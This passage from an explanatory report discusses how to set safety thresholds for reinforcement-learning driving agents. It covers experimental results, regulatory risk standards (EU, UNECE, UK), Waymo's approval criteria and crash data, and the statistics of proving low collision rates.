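Halving the tolerance from 0.4 to 0.2 reduced collisions by 4, 9 and 16 percentage points at the three traffic densities. In the densest traffic, this helped more than switching from a weighted reward to ranked aims with a tolerance of 0.4, which reduced collisions by less than 3 points. A designer who adopts a threshold but sets it poorly may therefore gain almost nothing.

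Abouelazm and colleagues tested no tolerance below 0.2. They expect a strict ranking to make the agent so cautious that it stands still, which implies that the car should begin to get stuck at some lower tolerance. There was no sign of this at 0.2, where almost every failed run by the agent trained with the ranking ended in a collision or off the road rather than in a standstill. A smaller tolerance might well have been even safer, with little loss of progress.

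Most other driving experiments that vary a threshold use a different kind. In *ExploreVLA*, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained a planner on NAVSIM with an extra reward for unusual paths whose safety scores met a threshold. The planner achieved its best overall driving score with a threshold of 0.9. This threshold determines which paths can earn the extra reward, but it doesn't restrict what the car may do. *CRLLK* (2025) describes a lane-keeping agent with separate limits on lane deviations and collisions. The paper includes learning curves for several values of one limit, and tests in simulation and in the real world, but safety and speed conflict much less in lane keeping than at an intersection.

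*Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative of these tests. The researchers trained an agent to merge onto a simulated highway with its expected safety cost limited to 0.1, 0.05, 0.01 or 0.001. A self-adjusting multiplier enforced the limit, and a separate check replaced actions that would soon lead to a collision.

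The average cost was highly sensitive to the limit, while the reward hardly changed. Loose limits led to unstable training and much higher costs. The strictest limit slowed training, and a limit of 0.01 gave the best cost and reward. So a stricter limit isn't always safer after a fixed amount of training. Because the limit had little effect on reward, a designer could adjust safety without giving up much speed, at least in this task.

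The test measured average cost, however, not collisions, and a lower cost doesn't always mean fewer collisions. In dense traffic, an agent with the limit but no separate check had an average cost of 0.23 and collided in 0.3% of runs. Adding the check reduced the cost to 0.02, but the collision rate was 1%. With only 400 runs per agent, that is about one collision against four, so the rates may not differ, but cutting the cost more than tenfold did not visibly reduce collisions.

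Li, Yuan and colleagues also trained the same algorithm with neither the limit nor the check. Adding the limit alone roughly halved the average cost at every traffic density. In dense traffic, collisions fell from 1% to 0.3% and the merge took about half a second longer. The comparison is useful because the algorithm stayed the same, but the drop in collisions is again only about three.

Changing the algorithm could matter just as much. One agent trained without a limit, using proximal policy optimization, a common method that keeps each change to the policy small. It collided in 0.3% of runs in dense traffic, the same rate as the full system, which had a limit, a check and a better way of estimating future rewards. In medium traffic, where both had trained, the agent without a limit collided in 1.8% of runs and the full system in 0.5%.

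## Choosing the acceptable level of risk

Driving experiments can show how a threshold changes the way a car drives, but neither they nor a perfect estimate of risk could show which collision rate is acceptable.

In the left-turn example, every floor that makes the car behave sensibly lets it turn in light traffic at a 4% collision risk, which would be unacceptable in practice. Real risks are far smaller, so the choice might be between one collision in a million turns and one in ten million. The safer option may add a few seconds to each turn. The riskier option saves passengers that time, but oncoming drivers and pedestrians bear part of the risk, and exact probabilities don't determine how to weigh the time against the risk.

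### Four possible standards

The least demanding standard is that the car be no more dangerous than a human driver. People already live with that risk, and replacing a driver with an equally safe machine leaves the roads as safe as before. But human drivers vary. Koopman (2023) told a US congressional committee that the average American record includes drunk and distracted drivers, people without seat belts, and cars too old to have good active safety features. Suppose a tenth of drivers crash ten times as often as the rest. The average crash rate is then 1.9 times that of the other drivers, so a car that only matched the average would be nearly twice as dangerous as most of the drivers around it.

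Others want a clear improvement on human drivers. *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper from Britain's Department for Transport, describes an earlier consultation by the law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland. Everyone who replied agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the standard. The commissions had suggested three: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who doesn't cause an at-fault accident, or safer than the average driver. The Scottish Law Commission records that some respondents thought all three were too low.

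One argument for a higher standard is that a machine never gets tired or drunk, so matching a good human driver is an unambitious goal. Another is that making the cars safer than careful and competent drivers could significantly increase public support for them, according to a DG Cities report that the Department cites.

The main argument against a higher standard is delay. If a car that is 20% safer than the drivers it would replace is held back for five years until it is 80% safer, people will die in those years whom it could have saved. This assumes that the car replaces average drivers. A driverless shuttle that takes over a bus route has to be compared with a bus, which is a harder test.

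An absolute rate, such as one death per ten million hours, avoids the need to choose a human driver for comparison. Like a fixed floor and unlike slack, it means the same thing whatever the alternative is, but it may be easy to meet on a quiet road and impossible on an icy one.

British health and safety law instead requires employers to make risks as low as reasonably practicable. An employer may stop only when a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. At the American valuation of $11.6 million per life, halving a rate of one death per ten million hours is worth about $0.58 per hour of driving. A manufacturer would have to fit a sensor that achieved this for $0.30 an hour, and probably one that cost $0.70, because $0.70 isn't grossly more than $0.58.

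This rule becomes stricter as safety equipment gets cheaper, whereas a manufacturer that meets a fixed limit has no reason to improve further. It therefore conflicts with satisficing. In a driving agent, it would work more like a penalty weight, because it sets the rate at which risk is traded against cost. Its weakness is that the manufacturer knows the costs much better than the regulator does.

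### What regulators and one developer require

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets conditions for approving fully automated vehicles in the EU. It defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable transport services and situations. Manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, but they must consider accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the technology where this information is available.

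The Commission gives the absolute rate only in a footnote, as a non-binding figure. It suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one per ten million hours, drawing on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer may use a different measure if it can show that the resulting risk is not unreasonable.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026 but left the footnote and the definition of unreasonable risk unchanged. It mainly adds requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. The car must avoid every collision with road users or obstacles in its path, and the approval authority sets the criteria for passing. The rules for ordinary roads allow for some unavoidable collisions. For example, if a hidden pedestrian steps out in front of the car, the car must slow by at least 20 km/h before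 impact.

In June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The new regulation is number 185 (UNECE, 2026). The Department for Transport quotes text that requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver", but only as "a general concept". Proposed wording for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply this concept, without presuming that any one approach is better. The UN rules therefore require a comparison with a human driver but set no numerical threshold.

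The Department expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027, whereas Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* gave a date about a month after adoption. Early 2027 seems more likely, because countries normally have six months to object to a new UN regulation.

Britain proposes the same standard. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent drivers and to improve road safety overall. The Department for Transport decided against a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early deployments would be too small to give statistically significant results, human collision rates vary between types of road, and collision records arrive too late to help decide whether to authorize a vehicle. The Department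 instead drafted ten principles about how the cars should behave, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather.

Waymo, an American operator of driverless taxis, has published the twelve criteria it uses to approve new software (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*). One compares the predicted number of collisions per million miles, at each level of severity, with a rate derived from human drivers. The prediction combines actual collisions with simulations of how near misses could have ended. Another criterion compares the car with a reference driver in conflicts that other road users start. Waymo's reference is a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict. A separate criterion covers improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars, including their estimated contribution to collisions, so a car that froze at every intersection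 would fail.

Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets. They argue that industry and regulators will need to agree on minimum benchmarks, but should first discuss which metrics to use. Senior staff consider all the criteria together before approving a release, with no lexicographic order that would give one criterion absolute priority over the others.

Approval includes a maximum mileage for the fleet, which limits the total expected harm. For example, if Waymo predicted one serious collision per 10 million miles, a cap of 1 million miles would limit the expected number to 0.1. A limit on the total risk of a single drive works the same way.

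### Crash rates on real roads

Waymo also provides most of the evidence on how driverless cars compare with human drivers. The Department for Transport cites these results:

| Outcome | Miles driven by Waymo | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with serious injuries | 56.7 million | 85% |
| Pedestrian crashes with injuries | 56.7 million | 92% |
| Cyclist crashes with injuries | 56.7 million | 82% |
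| Motorcycle crashes with injuries | 56.7 million | 82% |
| Insurance claims for property damage | 25.3 million | 88% |
| Insurance claims for bodily injury | 25.3 million | 92% |

The crash figures come from Waymo's own peer-reviewed research and cover driving up to January 2025 with nobody behind the wheel. The insurance study used Waymo's data and compared the company's insurance claims with those of the overall driving population. The Department still relied on these figures in June 2026. It concluded that current driverless cars perform better than an average human driver, but warned that the findings cover only one company and may not apply in Britain.

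The UN and British standards refer to a careful driver, who is harder to beat than the average driver. But in the example where a tenth of drivers crash ten times as often as the rest, a car with a crash rate 85% below average would still crash 71% less often than a careful driver.

The results provide much less evidence about deaths. Americans drive very roughly 100 million miles for every road death, so human drivers would average only about half a death over 56.7 million miles. At an average of 30 miles per hour, the American rate is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, or three times the EU's indicative figure.

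### From a road rate to a safety value

A designer who adopts the EU's figure still has to convert it into a threshold for training. The figure counts deaths, whereas the safety value counts collisions, so the designer has to assume how many collisions are fatal. If one in a thousand is, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour corresponds to 10⁻⁴ collisions per hour. An hour has 36,000 steps of 0.1 seconds, so if the risk is the same at every step, the probability of a collision is

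p = 10⁻⁴ / 36,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ per step

Ignoring the tiny chance that an earlier collision has already ended the drive, the discounted sum of this risk over all future steps gives

safety value = −(p + γp + γ²p + …) = −p / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the safety value is −100p, where p is the probability of a crash per step, or about −0.00000028. A floor of −0.05 allows a crash probability about 180,000 times as high. A car whose safety value was −0.05 at every step would crash about once every three minutes.

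A floor of −0.00000028 would be useless, because a deep Q-network is unlikely to be accurate to seven decimal places. It would also be wrong, because risk isn't the same at every step. If left turns caused all the collisions and the car made ten of them an hour, each turn could have a collision risk of one in 100,000. To set a limit for each turn, the designer has to know how often the car will meet each kind of danger, which differs between cities.

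Discounting distorts the threshold further. The table shows how much a crash counts at γ = 0.99, and the highest probability of that crash that a floor of −0.05 would allow:

| Time until the crash | Weight | Highest probability allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 1 | 5% |
| 2 seconds | 0.82 | 6.1% |
| 10 seconds | 0.37 | 13.7% |
| 30 seconds | 0.049 | 100% |

Even a crash that is sure to happen passes the safety threshold if it is 30 seconds away. A car can usually avoid a crash with that much warning, but the safety value excludes the risks that the agent will accept later, which do count toward a crash rate on the road. Raising γ to 0.999 would give a crash 10 seconds away a weight of 0.90, but learning errors could then become ten times as large.

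If the reward also penalizes near misses, as Li and Czarnecki's does, the safety value can't be read as a crash probability. A value of −0.05 might mean a 5% chance of a crash or a 5% chance of passing another car too closely.

The choice of unit also matters. A limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour allows 3.3 deaths per billion kilometres in city traffic at 30 km/h, but only 0.8 on a motorway at 120 km/h. A car could also lower its hourly death rate by waiting at the side of the road. To match a limit on deaths, a designer could scale the collision penalty by the expected number of deaths, but would then need to predict how severe each collision will be.

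A more practical method is to train agents with several thresholds, measure how often each agent collides, and choose a threshold whose measured collision rate meets the standard. The designer then doesn't need to interpret the threshold, but is back to tuning it like a penalty weight.

### How much testing a limit requires

Choosing a threshold by its measured collision rate takes an enormous amount of driving when collisions are rare. Suppose a car completes n independent drives without a collision. If the true collision probability is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

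(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A thousand episodes without a collision therefore show only that the collision rate is probably below 0.3%. The bound is 3% for the 100 collision-free episodes of Deshpande and colleagues' ranked agents, and 0.03% for Bouton and colleagues' 10,000 collision-free turns.

By the same calculation, a manufacturer needs about 30 million hours of driving without a death to show that a car causes fewer than 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. The EU's small-series scheme, which still applies to uses other than valet parking, allows at most 1,500 registrations of a vehicle type per year. A fleet of 1,500 cars driving ten hours a day would take about five and a half years to reach 30 million hours. A single death would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours. A car with half the permitted death rate would have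 only a 22% chance of completing 30 million hours without a death.

Waymo's 56.7 million miles fall well short of this. If nobody had died in that distance, the upper bound on the death rate would be about 5 per 100 million miles, five times the rough American rate.

Software updates make the problem worse, because each new version may drive differently. Favarò and colleagues include data from earlier versions if it is still relevant to how the new one behaves. This saves a lot of driving, but a new fault would not show up in the old data.

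Developers can also count less serious events, which happen more often. Injury crashes and insurance claims gave Waymo useful results long before deaths could have. But inferring a death rate from these events assumes that the ratio of minor crashes to fatal ones is the same as for human drivers. The ratio may differ, because a driverless car might almost never have a minor crash but still fail to recognize an overturned truck at full speed.

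Waymo's mileage caps and gradual rollouts are a sensible response to this uncertainty. They reduce how many people a bad release can harm while the company collects evidence, though they can't prove that a release meets the risk limit.

### Different limits for different situations

A limit can also vary with the situation. Under the European Commission's rules, a car that turns across oncoming traffic should normally not force anyone to slow down. If dense traffic justifies it, the car may do so, but only while the oncoming vehicle is more than a minimum time from the point where their paths cross. The rules assume that the oncoming driver reacts within ρ = 1.5 seconds and brakes at no more than β = 3 metres per second squared. At speed v, a driver who has to stop before the crossing point then needs to be at least this many seconds away:

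t = ρ + v / 2β

This is 2.9 seconds at 30 km/h, 3.8 seconds at 50 km/h and 4.7 seconds at 70 km/h. Li and Czarnecki penalized near misses of less than three seconds at any speed, so an agent trained with their limit could learn to make turns at 50 km/h that these rules would forbid.

Here the limit varies because braking takes longer at higher speeds, but the aim is still that the oncoming driver can stop. It is harder to justify accepting a higher risk of collision where traffic is worse. A single limit on total risk can also leave some people at higher risk without anyone intending it. Suppose that human drivers in a city cause 80 deaths a year among people in cars and 20 among pedestrians, and that driverless cars would cause 20 and 30. Total deaths would halve, but pedestrian deaths would rise by 50%.

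*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* discusses how to avoid shifting risk to vulnerable groups in this way. One of the British draft principles rules out a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. Under the EU rules, protecting people outside the car must not come second to protecting those inside. A designer could apply such a rule in training by having the agent learn a separate safety value, with its own threshold, for collisions with pedestrians. But each separate limit needs its own evidence, and if pedestrians may account for only a fifth of the 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, proving that the car meets the pedestrian limit takes 150 million hours without a pedestrian death.

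### Who should set the limit

Under the EU rules, manufacturers mostly set the acceptable level of risk themselves. They understand their own systems best, but they earn money from every trip, and a company that accepts more risk can start operating sooner. At Waymo, technical specialists recommend targets, a committee of senior leaders reviews them, and a safety board approves them. Doing this before each evaluation makes it harder to lower a target for a release that has missed it, but all three groups work for the company.

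Governments have a better claim than manufacturers to decide how much risk pedestrians should bear, because pedestrians never agreed to a manufacturer's terms. But the public may not be able to give governments a numerical threshold. In workshops that the British government commissioned, people found it easier to describe good driving as behaviour than as statistics. Their support for the "careful and competent" standard was moderate, and grew when they understood that it was higher than the average driver's standard.

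Governments could set limits on the harm that driverless cars cause on the road, including separate limits for vulnerable groups, and leave the training threshold to designers. Regulating the threshold itself would be a mistake, because two cars with the same threshold can have very different collision rates if their discount factors, time steps or network errors differ.
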